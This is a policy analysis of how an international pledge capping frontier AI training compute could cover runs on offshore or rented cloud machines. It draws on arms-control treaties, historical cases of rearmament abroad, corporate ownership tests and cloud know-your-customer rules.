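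The CWC splits the same task into separate duties. Article VII, as quoted by the OPCW, which oversees the treaty, requires a party to prohibit people and companies on its territory, or anywhere else under its jurisdiction, from doing what the treaty forbids. The party must not permit such work "in any place under its control". It must also extend its criminal law to its nationals abroad, but this duty covers only natural persons, meaning human beings. When the OPCW reports on whether a country's law applies outside its territory, it likewise checks whether the law covers "natural persons possessing its nationality". A country may also cover its companies' work abroad, but the treaty does not require it.

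Applied to an AI lab, this wording would require A to prosecute its citizens who flew to C to work on the run, but would not require it to prosecute the subsidiary that employed them. If the subsidiary hired only foreigners, A would have nobody in C to prosecute.

The phrase about places also works badly for rented compute. When a ministry rents 2,000 chips for six weeks, it controls what the chips do, but the provider controls the building. The BWC's "under its control anywhere" suits this case better because it can apply to the work, regardless of who runs the site.

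BWC members have since discussed wider wording. A committee text at the 2011 BWC Review Conference called for measures that also apply to "natural or legal persons possessing their nationality" anywhere, if a country's constitution and international law allow it. Legal persons include companies, so this wording would cover a company registered in A that rents machines in C in its own name, but not a subsidiary registered in B.

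The table applies the clauses to an AI lab from A, on the assumption that A's government did not direct the run.

| Clause | A's company rents in C in its own name | Its subsidiary in B rents in C | A's citizens work on the run in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWC, Article IV | Covered on a broad reading of "jurisdiction" | Not covered | Covered on a broad reading |
| CWC, duty about territory | Arguable: the company is in A, the machines are not | Not covered | Not covered |
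| CWC, duty about nationals abroad | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| BWC committee text, 2011 | Covered, where the constitution allows | Not covered | Covered, where the constitution allows |

None of the four covers the subsidiary directly, but its parent may still break the law by helping it. The CWC also forbids a party to assist anyone in banned work, and a company in A may not do what the treaty forbids A to do. If the parent sent code, money or engineers to the subsidiary, it would be breaking the law at home. Article III of the BWC bans passing weapons, equipment or means of delivery to "any recipient whatsoever, directly or indirectly", and the *Final Document of the Seventh Review Conference* (2011) confirms that this includes recipients below the level of a state. A pledge on AI training that borrowed only the clauses on territory and nationals, and not those on assistance,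 would lose its best means of restricting foreign subsidiaries.

### German rearmament abroad

The Treaty of Versailles, which disarmed Germany after the First World War, restricted both what could be done on German territory and what the German state itself could do. Article 191 prohibited building or acquiring submarines "in Germany". Article 198 barred Germany's armed forces from including any air force, without limiting the ban to German territory. Under Article 179, Germany also promised not to send military missions to other countries.

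In 1922, three German shipbuilding groups founded a company in the Netherlands, the Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS), with the German navy's support. German engineers there designed submarines for foreign customers. Yards in the Netherlands, Finland and Spain built the boats, and German crews helped with the trials. One boat built in Finland served as the prototype for the small submarines that Germany built in the 1930s.

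IvS looked like a Dutch design office with export orders, and by the later *Barcelona Traction* test it was Dutch. The Netherlands had not signed the Treaty of Versailles. Because Article 191 applied only in Germany, the company's designs and the foreign boats may well have complied with the article's wording, even though they helped the German navy mainly by preserving its skills.

The German army's sites in the Soviet Union are harder to justify. From 1925 to 1933, it ran a secret flying school at Lipetsk, where about 120 fighter pilots trained on Dutch-built Fokkers. A tank school called Kama opened near Kazan at the end of the 1920s. The German state itself was sending soldiers abroad to train for a prohibited air force. The trainees nominally left the army and travelled as civilians. Allied inspectors could go anywhere in Germany but had no right to visit Lipetsk. The Soviet government,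 which was not a party to the treaty either, wanted German expertise in return for its silence.

Part of this cooperation became public in December 1926, when the *Manchester Guardian* reported on it and the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann denounced it in the German parliament. The government fell the next day. But the Allied inspectors left Germany for good the following month, Lipetsk stayed open, and Kama began its courses later.

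No one ever closed the gap. The schools shut in 1933 because relations between Berlin and Moscow collapsed after Hitler came to power. In March 1935 Hitler openly rejected the treaty's military limits, and in June Britain signed a naval agreement that allowed Germany to have submarines. Germany commissioned its first new submarine, U-1, eleven days later.

The two cases show different weaknesses in a pledge. IvS benefited from a rule tied to a place, which better wording could have fixed. Lipetsk already breached the existing wording, but the Allies had no right to inspect the site and lacked the will to act once they knew about it.

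### Libya's centrifuges

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Libya had agreed not to manufacture "or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons, whether the work was done at home or abroad and wherever the parts came from. In the late 1990s it nevertheless began buying a uranium enrichment plant from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. Such plants use thousands of centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that concentrate the kind of uranium a bomb needs.

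A factory in Malaysia made many of the parts. According to a Malaysian police report of February 2004, the Khan network's agent B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman based in Dubai, ordered 14 kinds of components from SCOPE, which shipped them to Dubai in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003. SCOPE said it believed they were for the oil and gas industry, and the police accepted that it had not known their purpose. Malaysia had no comprehensive export-control law at the time. Each piece could pass for an ordinary machine part, and the buyer on the paperwork was a trading company in Dubai.

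Intelligence agencies had been watching the network. In October 2003, the German-owned ship *BBC China*, on its way to Libya, was diverted to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts. Some of the crates carried SCOPE's name. Libya gave up its weapons programs that December.

The UN Security Council responded on 28 April 2004 by adopting Resolution 1540, which requires every state to prohibit private actors from making, acquiring or transferring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and from assisting or financing such work. States must also control exports and shipments through their ports, including the money and services behind them. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind all UN members, so a country like Malaysia could not avoid the rule by declining to sign. Writing the rule into national law took longer,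 and Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act only in 2010.

A similar resolution on AI training would bind host states that have promised nothing, so C would have to regulate its data centers whether or not it had joined the project. But any of the Security Council's five permanent members could veto it, and four of them did not even sign the non-binding statement of September 2026.

### Where the comparison with rented compute fails

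Officials at Taranto could inspect crates, but when a company rents machines that are already in C, no controlled equipment needs to cross a border for the run. The company only has to send data in and get a file back. A customs officer could have found the hard drives that the Chinese engineers carried to Malaysia, but the engineers could have avoided the trip by accepting a slow transfer or using a faster network.

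A company that trains abroad also has the advantage of speed. Lipetsk operated for eight years, and IvS had worked for thirteen by the time U-1 entered service, but a frontier training run may need only 100 days. An exchange of diplomatic notes could take longer than that, and by the time it ended the machines would be doing other work for other customers.

Offshore AI training also differs from these cases in what the state brings home. Germany got trained people and tested designs from its foreign sites, but it still had to build its submarines and aircraft in German factories, where inspectors could have seen them if they had still been in the country. Libya still had to assemble and run its centrifuges. A model trained abroad is already finished when it comes home, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did, so inspectors making a last check at home would have much less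 to find.

The host's role also differs, and not entirely in the company's favour. The Soviet government knew what Lipetsk was for and protected it, whereas C's government may know nothing about the run and have no wish to shelter it. The cloud provider has a customer account, payment records and logs of how many chips the customer used, and it can cut off access in minutes without sending anyone to the site. The Allies had no such way to stop the work at Lipetsk. A's partners would have one only if C's law or the provider's contract obliged the provider to cut off access, and if the provider knew that the small company from B was working for A.

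## Which training runs should count as the state's own?

Even if the provider in C learned that the small company from B was working for A, the members of the joint project would still need a rule under which the run counted as A's. General international law attributes few private companies' training runs to a state, so the treaty would have to specify the link itself, known as a coverage test. Drafters can choose among six tests: where the machines are, who owns the chips, who operates the data center, where the customer is incorporated, who ultimately controls the customer, and who receives the finished model.

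"Customer" here means the company or agency that decides what the chips will train, even if it owns the machines itself.

### Six coverage tests

Under a place test, a run counts as A's if the chips that perform it are in A. This covers every run in the country, including one by a foreign company that rents machines there, but no runs abroad. It is the easiest test to apply because A's inspectors already have authority over every building in A and don't need to know who the customer is.

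Under a chip-owner test, a run counts as A's if a company or agency of A owns the chips, wherever they are. The test covers offshore compute but not rented compute. It also covers runs with no other connection to A, such as a French laboratory's run on machines that A's telephone company owns in C. To apply the test, governments would need a register of chips and their owners. Even a good register could mislead, because companies often finance chips through a separate firm that holds the title, and that firm may be in another country.

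The operator of a data center here means whoever administers the servers, assigns them to customers and can cut a customer off. In a colocation building, the operator is the tenant, not the landlord. An operator test is attractive for enforcement because it puts the duty on the party that holds the usage records and can cut off service. But it would assign most of the world's rented runs to the United States, whose companies dominate the cloud business, and the Netherlands' pledge would not cover runs by a Dutch company that rents from one of them. Operators would also have to add up each customer's use over months, perhaps across several account names.

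Under a registration test, the run counts as A's if the customer is an agency of A or a company incorporated there. A clerk can check this in minutes from the rental contract and a company register. The test covers A's companies when they rent abroad in their own names, but a company can escape it by founding a subsidiary in B.

Under a control test, a training run counts as A's if the person, company or agency that ultimately controls the company doing the training, through shares, votes or contracts, is from A. This covers subsidiaries and shell companies whose shareholders only hold shares for someone else, but not a truly independent contractor who trains a model for a fee. The test is expensive to apply because someone has to trace the beneficial owner through countries that may keep ownership secret.

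A recipient test covers the contractor by counting the run as A's if A's government, or a person or company from A, receives the weights or gains the power to decide who may use them. Without the second condition, a ministry could avoid the test by leaving the weights on a server in C and using the model over the network. Two serious drawbacks are that the test applies only once there is a model to receive, which is too late to prevent the run, and that a copied file leaves little evidence. The test also needs an exception for published models, because when a developer posts weights for anyone to download, as DeepSeek did with V3, people in every country receive them.

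### Four runs, six answers

Suppose A has pledged that no run above 10^26 FLOP will take place outside the joint project. Four runs of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP each then come to light.

In the home run, a company from A trains a model in its own data center in A. In the rented run, the same company rents machines in C, in its own name, from a cloud provider based in D, trains a model on them and downloads the weights. In the affiliate's run, a company in B that is 40 percent owned by a firm from A trains a model on its own machines in B and keeps the model. In the commissioned run, A's ministry pays an independent start-up in B to train a model. The start-up rents machines in C from the same provider and sends the ministry the weights.

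Each cell in the table shows which state a test assigns the run to. State A's pledge covers the run wherever the cell contains A.

| Test | Home run | Rented run | Affiliate's run | Commissioned run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the machines | A | C | B | C |
| Owner of the chips | A | D | B | D |
| Operator of the data center | A | D | B | D |
| Customer's registration | A | A | B | B |
| Control of the customer | A | A | A or B | B |
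| Recipient of the model | A | A | B | A, and B if the start-up keeps a copy |

No single test covers all four runs. The tests for place, chip owner and operator cover only the home run, and the registration test adds the rented run. Only the recipient test covers the commissioned run, and only the control test could cover the affiliate's run. A pledge meant to cover all four therefore needs both the control and recipient tests, which are the hardest to apply.

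If C and D also joined the project and the treaty used all six tests, the rented run would count for A, C and D at once. This overlap is useful for a ban because any of the three states could end the run. C could send inspectors, D could order its provider to cut off the customer, and A could order its company to stop. Overlap would be a problem if the treaty gave each state a compute allowance, because one run would use up part of three allowances.

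The danger is greater if each member picks its own test. Suppose A counts runs by where they take place and C by where the customer is registered. A can then say that the rented run took place in C, and C can say that the customer is a company from A, so neither counts it. Tax law once left the same kind of gap. In 2013 a US Senate inquiry found that an Apple subsidiary had no tax residence anywhere, because Ireland looked at where a company was managed and the United States at where it was incorporated. Members of a joint project would need to adopt the same list of tests.

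### Does a 40 percent stake count?

A percentage rule quickly settles whether the affiliate's run counts as A's. The run counts if the treaty requires a quarter of the shares, but not if it requires more than half. The American chip rule combines a 50 percent test with a headquarters test. Companies can plan around any such figure, for instance by stopping at 49 percent.

Who controls the affiliate depends on who owns the other 60 percent. If one family in B holds it, the family decides and the firm from A can do little. If thousands of small investors hold it and the owners of only 70 percent of all shares vote, the firm from A's 40 percent stake gives it 57 percent of the votes cast, enough to choose the board. A shareholder may also control a company through a contract that, for example, lets it veto the budget.

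Chains of companies also complicate a percentage rule. If a firm from A owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns 60 percent of a laboratory, the firm's share of the laboratory is only 36 percent, yet it can outvote the other owners at both levels. The rule has to specify whether to multiply the shares or follow majority control down the chain. It also has to specify whether to add together the shares of separate firms from A, such as three that own 20 percent each.

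Control is the better measure of who could have stopped the run, but it is easier to dispute, and the run may be over before the dispute is settled. A treaty could use ownership percentages to decide which state has the burden of proof. Above half, the run would count as A's without further inquiry. Between a quarter and a half, it would count unless A showed that someone else was in control. Below a quarter, the accusing state would have to prove that A was in control. For the affiliate's run, A would have to produce evidence about the family in B. A's own firm could probably get that evidence because it is a large shareholder.

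### How companies divide up their emissions

Companies that report greenhouse gas emissions also have to decide what to count when they share a factory or rent an office. Most follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a private accounting standard. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the standard offers three approaches: equity share, financial control and operational control. Under equity share, a company that owns 40 percent of a factory counts 40 percent of its emissions. Under either control approach, the company counts all of them if it has control and none otherwise. Deloitte's *2.3 Control Approach* gives the example of a company that owns half of a joint venture but has full financial control, and so counts 100 percent of the venture's emissions.

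Equity share works for emissions because there is no threshold. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whichever company reports it, and the shares add up to the right total. The method doesn't work for a pledge that limits the size of training runs, because dividing a run among its owners can put every share under the limit. The affiliate's run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP would count as 0.6 × 10^26 for the owner from A and 0.9 × 10^26 for the owners from B. Both shares are below the limit of 10^26, so the run would not breach any state's pledge even though it exceeds the limit. A control approach avoids this by assigning the whole run to one owner. If drafters also want to count minority owners, they should assign the full run to each of them.

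The standard also lets a company report by equity share or by control, and choose between operational and financial control, according to Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *GHGP Corporate Standard Requirements* (2026). If two partners in a shared operation choose differently, they can count too much or too little of its emissions. For example, one partner might own 60 percent of a factory and control it, while the other owns 40 percent. If the larger partner reports by control and the smaller by equity share, together they report 140 percent of the factory's emissions. If they swap approaches, they report 60 percent.

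A working group has been reconsidering these options. In January 2025 most of its members favoured dropping equity share, and they agreed to keep a revised form of financial control, according to minutes from the GHG Protocol (2025). The group also had to consider whether to require a single approach so that reports would be easier to compare, according to slides the GHG Protocol (2025) prepared for an April meeting. A joint project has a stronger reason to require one, because an entrant free to choose could pick whichever approach left out its own companies.

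The parallel with emissions accounting is weakest for rented compute. A cloud customer normally counts the emissions from rented servers as indirect emissions from a service it buys, and the provider counts them as its own. By that logic, the rented run would count as D's. This is reasonable for emissions because the provider chooses the site and the electricity, but the customer decides whether the servers train a frontier model.

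### Adding up sites, companies and stages

Splitting a run among companies, like splitting it among three countries, can put each part below the limit. Suppose a parent company in A has three subsidiaries. The first trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and passes the weights to the second, which trains it further with the same amount and passes it to the third to do the same. No subsidiary has used more than half the limit, but the final model took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

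Scher and colleagues have a good rule for deciding which chips to count together. Their draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if fast connections link them, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together", so chips can count as one cluster even when they are far apart or have different owners. However, their definition of a training run does not specify whether successive runs on the same model count together.

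A stricter definition would count all the training that went into a set of weights, regardless of who did it or where, and attribute the full total to every participating company. Because this definition adds up compute by model, not by company, a corporate group that trains ten unrelated models with 2 × 10^25 FLOP each has not trained a frontier model, even though it has used 2 × 10^26 FLOP in total.

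Counting by model can be harsh on small developers. If a laboratory downloads a published model that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train and refines it with another 2 × 10^25, it crosses the limit although it did less than a fifth of the computing. The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids this for models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. It does not count the original run, and only its refinement limit applies to further training on them.

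### Should the pledge limit runs or machines?

A limit on total computing capacity would avoid some of this arithmetic, since chips are easier to count than operations. At half their rated speed, about 6,400 H100s would take a year to perform 10^26 FLOP, so if A's companies and agencies together never had more than that, they could not finish a forbidden run any sooner.

But such a cap would be far too strict for most countries. A country with 50,000 H100s that run chatbots, translate documents and read medical scans has enough hardware to perform 10^26 FLOP in 47 days, even if nobody there plans to train anything large. It would have to give up most of its ordinary AI services to join. A higher cap would allow those services but also leave enough hardware for a hidden training run.

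Scher and colleagues instead base inspection on a cluster's capacity. Their draft requires any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared and monitored facility, where it could continue permitted work. They chose that figure because 16 H100s, running 8-bit calculations at half their top speed, would take two years to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. With a limit of 10^26, the same reasoning would allow unmonitored clusters of up to 1,600 H100s, which would make inspection much easier.

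Either kind of capacity rule also has to count rented machines. If it covers only chips that A's companies own, a company can stay under the limit and still rent 100,000 H100s abroad for 24 days. The treaty could assign chips to the customer during the rental and to the owner when they are idle. That would also prevent the same chips from counting against two states' allowances.

### Paying for a run abroad

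Instead of using the recipient test for the commissioned run, drafters can forbid A, and everyone under its authority, to finance or commission a frontier run outside the project. The breach then occurs when the ministry signs the contract, before any training. The evidence is budgets, contracts and bank transfers in A, which A's own auditors can examine without asking C for anything.

"Finance" needs a careful definition. A pension fund in A that owns 2 percent of a foreign AI company helps to pay for its training runs, and so does a hospital in A that subscribes to the company's chatbot. Few countries would accept a rule that prohibited both. The duty could instead cover payment for a particular run, or payment in return for the weights or exclusive use of the model. It should apply to private companies too, or a ministry could ask a friendly manufacturer to sign the contract.

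This duty would still not cover a ministry that buys a model a start-up has already trained at its own expense, but a recipient test would. The two rules work well together because the ban on commissioning can stop a run before it starts, and the recipient test removes much of the reward for evading the ban.

### What existing drafts and laws cover

The draft by Scher and colleagues implies several tests for whether a training run is a state's own, but does not list them. Article I requires each party to prevent forbidden development "within their borders and jurisdictions". Since the phrase mentions borders separately, "jurisdictions" presumably means something wider than territory, which supports counting the rented run as A's. The ban on training does not refer to ownership or control, so the affiliate's run is probably B's alone.

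The commissioned run is harder to decide. Article I also forbids a party itself to "seek to develop" superintelligence "by any means", and Article II presumes that unauthorized development above the limits has that aim. The other members could argue that a ministry that orders such a run is seeking to develop superintelligence, wherever the contractor is. A's lawyers would probably reply that Article IV is the specific rule and mentions only runs that a party conducts or permits.

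The draft is clearest in its article on forbidden research, which bans "funding, procuring, hosting" and other kinds of help. The commentary describes a company in one jurisdiction that employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of the three states would be responsible for the part that takes place in its jurisdiction. This case is almost the same as the opening example, but the list of banned help covers research and is missing from the article on training, where a drafter could add it.

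The draft's presumption against selling or transferring chips to non-members would normally stop A's telephone company from shipping any to a data center in C if C did not join. The restriction on cloud access that Koopmanschap and Barten found in the draft is weaker than it sounds. Article I denies non-members unsupervised AI infrastructure in general terms, but according to the commentary, they could still rent monitored chips in member states, and a ban on such rentals appears only as a possible addition.

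An older draft was wider in one respect. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would have each state prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. The clause names no territory or nationality. Because it includes possession, it would cover the ministry that receives the weights, even if someone else trained the model. A later article of the draft, on national regulation, refers to developers "under said State Party's jurisdiction", but the draft does not define jurisdiction.

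The European Union's AI Act uses a different link, the market where a company offers its model. Under *Article 2*, the Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are located. If the company behind the rented run sold access to its model in Paris, the Act would apply to it even though A, C and D were all outside the EU. The Act also covers those who commission models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider is whoever "develops or has a general-purpose AI model developed" and markets it under its own name.

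A market test suits a law meant to protect people from products, but it can't be the basis of a pledge about training, because a company can train a model and never sell it. The Commission does count some in-house use as placing a model on the market, for example when the model is essential to a service for others. But a ministry that kept its model secret would not offer it on any market. The Act also excludes systems marketed exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found similar exceptions in many of the other jurisdictions it examined.

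Access to markets could still serve as a penalty. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an international body that would certify states, rather than companies or AI projects, for meeting common standards of oversight. Certified states could refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. This would give states like C a commercial reason to supervise their data centers. But customs officials would need a coverage test to decide whether a model that A's company trained in C came from A or from C. The proposal also concerns civilian AI, so it would not cover a defence ministry's model.

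### Narrow or broad coverage?

A narrow pledge, limited to A's territory and agencies, has a clear scope, and A has the power to keep it and let inspectors confirm compliance. A broad pledge makes A answerable for companies in B and machines in C, where its officials have no authority, so an honest government could breach it unknowingly. Members might then have long disputes about minority shareholdings.

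Host states may also resist. C might regard A's orders to a company on its soil as interference, and its privacy law might stop the provider from handing over customer records. In 1996 the EU prohibited European companies from obeying certain American sanctions on trade with Cuba, Iran and Libya. A company under such a law cannot obey both its host state and the foreign state that claims authority over it.

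The argument for broad coverage is that a narrow pledge may require the entrant to give up almost nothing, because its companies could legally keep training frontier models in C. A registration test would change little, since a company can easily set up a new subsidiary, as the Chinese developer in Malaysia did.

The argument for broad coverage is stronger while most possible host states remain outside the project. But A need not promise the same thing about every run. It can guarantee that none will take place on its territory and that none of its agencies will conduct, commission or receive one, because these are within the government's power. For companies that its nationals control abroad, it can promise to ban such runs, investigate suspicions and punish the parent at home. Where a national holds between a quarter and a half of a company and A shows that someone else controls it, it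 may be enough to require the shareholder to report any frontier run it learns of. A can keep all these promises without giving orders to a data center in C, which removes much of the conflict with host states, but it must find out which foreign companies its nationals control and which of those rent large amounts of compute.

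## Can cloud providers find out who their customers are?

Cloud providers know how many chips each account uses, for how long, and which card or bank account pays, but they often know much less about the people behind the account. In 2021 the US Department of Commerce asked what providers collected from new customers. The replies described no common practice beyond collecting an email address and a means of payment.

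Governments have long required banks to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is and who owns or controls that customer. Microsoft proposed something similar for AI computing in 2023. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, then worked out the idea in detail for the United States, where providers had no duty to verify customers before giving them access to advanced chips.

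### How the checks would work

Egan and Heim would apply thorough checks only to customers who use enough compute to train a frontier model. They suggested starting with a threshold of about the compute used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached at the time, and reviewing it regularly. A provider can estimate how much compute a customer has used without looking at the customer's code or data, because it bills by the chip-hour and knows how fast each chip is.

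Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and the subsidiary from the opening example rents 23,400 H100s. The provider can't easily tell how fast the chips are running, so it assumes their full rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. The account would therefore reach the threshold after about 28 million chip-hours, on day 50. Egan and Heim propose warnings at, for instance, 50 and 80 percent, which would come on days 25 and 40. If the chips run at half speed, the training is only half finished on day 50. A customer that hasn't completed the checks by day 50 loses access.

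The provider would usually know much earlier, because an order for 23,400 chips requires talks with a sales team and an advance reservation. Egan and Heim expect most customers to be far below or far above the threshold, so few would cross it by accident. But crossing it doesn't prove that a customer has trained a frontier model. Developers also use compute for experiments, which can bring the total to two to four times that of the final run, and a company with a popular chatbot could cross the threshold without training anything.

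The customer would then have to identify itself. Egan and Heim's list includes proof of incorporation, the registered office, the directors and a tax number. For key staff and beneficial owners, it adds date of birth, nationality, home address and an identity document number. The provider would check these details against government registries. Customers of this size have usually given the same information to their banks, so collecting it should not be hard. The provider would also ask what the compute is for and, where relevant, who will sublet it.

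Next, the provider would compare the customer with a risk profile written by the government. Many of the proposed warning signs, such as a place on the Entity List or a board with close ties to a "country of concern", serve American export policy. Others would suit any pledge, including money from an unclear source and a request for much more compute than developers of leading models normally use.

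The provider would report customers who fit the profile and keep records of the compute it supplied or refused. It would also watch for changes, such as a customer that said it would run a finished model but seems to be training a new one. Detecting such changes is harder than checking a customer's identity, because some cloud services encrypt the customer's work so the provider can't read it. Because a report alone would not stop a training run, Egan and Heim would let the government order a provider to pause or end service to a customer that breaks the rules.

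### The American proposal of January 2024

The US government first began writing identity rules for cloud customers because hackers were renting American servers for attacks and moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Department of Commerce to propose a rule requiring providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 extended the planned rule to foreign resellers of American cloud services and added a proposed requirement to report foreigners who train large AI models.

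The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined the two orders in one proposed rule. The rule would have applied to all infrastructure as a service, whatever its size, including free trials. Each American provider would have needed written procedures for collecting and verifying customers' details, known as a customer identification program.

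Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have had to collect a name, address, email address, telephone number and means of payment. A company would also have had to state where it was organized, where it would use the service and who its beneficial owners were. The provider would have recorded the IP addresses the customer used to access the account. It could have verified identities with documents, other methods or both, as long as it reached a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. The department dropped the idea of collecting national identity numbers because commenters persuaded it that verifying them would be too burdensome.

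Under the proposal, an American company with only American owners would have been exempt from the checks. But if a company from A had rented machines through a Delaware subsidiary, the provider would have had to verify the subsidiary's foreign owners. The checks would have applied to customers from any foreign country, so a Dutch customer would have gone through the same ones as a Chinese customer.

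Providers would have had to specify in their programs when they would refuse, limit, monitor or close the account of someone they couldn't verify. They would have had to keep the records for two years after a customer closed or last used an account. They would also have had to certify their programs to the department every year and report how many foreign accounts remained unverified.

A provider would also have had to report, within 15 days, any transaction that it knew could let a foreign person train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Knowledge included awareness that this was highly probable, so a provider could not have escaped the duty by avoiding the facts. The report would have had to name the customer and its ultimate beneficial owner, estimate the number of computing operations, give the expected start and end dates of the training, and identify the type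 of chip.

The proposal would also have required an American company that invested in a foreign start-up, and paid partly in cloud credits, to report the deal if it had reason to believe the start-up would use the credits for such a model. An American company that trained a model for a foreign client in someone else's building would have had to report the training run. This would have covered the commissioned run when the contractor was an American cloud provider.

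The department left it to later rules to decide how large a model must be before it has to be reported. Biden's order had set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations, but it applied only to training on a large cluster in a single data center, so a customer who split a run among three countries could have fallen outside it.

Foreign subsidiaries of American providers were a larger gap. The department agreed with commenters that such a subsidiary was not an American provider. If the provider from D in the opening example were American and ran the site in C through a local company that owned the machines, the main duties would probably not have applied. If the local company only resold its parent's capacity, it could have counted as a foreign reseller, so the duties for otherwise identical data centers could have depended on who owned the servers.

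President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the instruction to collect AI training reports but left his own 2021 order in place. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg later listed Commerce Department rules that were planned, completed or withdrawn, but not the cloud identity rule. The omission is weak evidence because the firm selected only rules that affect international trade. The proposal appears to have stalled, but neither source shows whether the department has formally dropped it. The remote-access rule of November 2026 has its own two layers of customer checks for export control.

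### Identity rules in India and China

In 2022, India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, ordered data centers, cloud providers and sellers of virtual private networks (VPNs) to record their customers' validated names, addresses and contact numbers, along with the purpose of the service and each customer's "ownership pattern". Providers must keep this information for at least five years after the customer leaves. The order applies however much compute a customer uses, and it doesn't require reports on AI training.

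China's Cybersecurity Law has required real-name registration for many network services since 2017. Alibaba Cloud, for example, asks customers to verify their identity before they can buy servers in mainland China. Large providers can therefore register customers routinely, but the registered customer may not be the one who will use the finished model, since a shell company can have a real name and a valid registration.

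The table compares India's directions with the American proposal and the scheme by Egan and Heim.

| | Egan and Heim | US proposal, 2024 | India, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who goes through the checks | Customers near or above a compute threshold | Foreign customers and owners of any size | All customers |
| What the provider learns about owners | Individuals with 25 percent or substantial control | Individuals with 25 percent or substantial control | "Ownership pattern" |
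| How long it keeps records | No fixed period | Two years after last use or closure | At least five years after the customer leaves |
| What it reports about AI training | Customers who fit a high-risk profile | Known foreign training of large models | Nothing |

### Do identity checks defeat shell companies?

Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how easily a stranger could get an untraceable company. Posing as consultants, they sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. International standards required these firms to identify their clients. The researchers randomly varied the emails so that some appeared to come from ordinary customers and others suggested a risk of corruption or terrorist financing.

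Of the replies, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent did not ask for any identity document. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding firms of the rules made them no more likely to comply, even when the email mentioned penalties. When the customer offered extra money to avoid the rules, fewer firms asked for certified documents.

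The researchers published these results in 2012, and they tested company-formation agents, not cloud providers. An agent earns a modest fee and may never hear from the client again. A cloud provider with an order for 23,400 chips has months of contact with the customer and a large bill to collect, so it has its own reasons to look closely. But its checks may depend on documents from one of these agents. If the agent never learned who owned the trading company in B, the company's certificate is genuine, but the provider learns nothing about A from it.

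In the case of the Chinese developer that rented chips through a Malaysian company, a provider that asked about the company's beneficial owners would have had to look behind its offshore parent, perhaps with only the customer's word as evidence. But this provider knew who the customer was and had itself suggested the local company. Better forms would not have helped, because the provider was also trying to avoid attention.

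Penalties would have mattered more. Egan and Heim write that American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, when regulators did not enforce them. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, reports rose sharply, but customers also became more evasive. The American cloud proposal allowed civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction, and up to 20 years in prison for willful violations. Fines on that scale could deter even a large provider.

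The definition of an owner is another weak point. In the American proposal, a beneficial owner is an individual who owns at least 25 percent of the customer or exercises substantial control over it. Five people who each own 20 percent all fall below that threshold, although anyone who directs them may count as exercising substantial control. If A's defence ministry owns every share of a company in B, no individual owns any of it. The provider would have to name an official who exercises substantial control, and the ministry might not appear on the form.

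If the parent is a large company on A's stock exchange, there may be no individual who holds 25 percent. The provider might then list only the chief executive, who could be a citizen of another country. Police looking for a money launderer need the names of people, but a pledge with a control test also requires the name of the ultimate parent, the country where it is headquartered and any government that owns or directs it.

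### Ownership registers

A public register of owners would let a provider check a customer's answers. In 2023, Egan and Heim hoped that a new American reporting duty would make shell companies less useful. The duty took effect in January 2024 and required most small companies in the United States to give the Treasury the names of their beneficial owners. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States. The duty now covers only foreign companies that register to do business there, and they need not report American owners. A subsidiary that A's company forms in Delaware is therefore exempt.

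The European Union once required its members to let anyone look up a company's beneficial owners. In November 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down this requirement as too great an intrusion on privacy. Under a law adopted in 2024, authorities and banks can search the registers, and so can people with a legitimate interest in fighting money laundering, such as journalists. A cloud provider looking for an undeclared training run does not clearly belong to any of these groups. A joint project whose members include EU states would need to give providers access by law, or have an authority search the registers for them.

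Even a complete register contains only what companies report about themselves, so a nominee who agrees to pose as a company's owner can enter her own name. The provider then has to notice that someone with no background in AI and no visible fortune has ordered a hundred days on 23,400 chips. Few customers place orders this large, so Egan and Heim suggest that a government team could investigate some of them directly and carry out spot checks. This would be a better defence against a careful nominee than requiring companies to report more information.

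### Resellers and nominee customers

Suppose a provider supplies 20,000 chips to a reseller with forty customers. The provider checks the reseller and finds a real business with known owners. If one customer uses half the chips for a training run, the provider sees only the reseller's total use.

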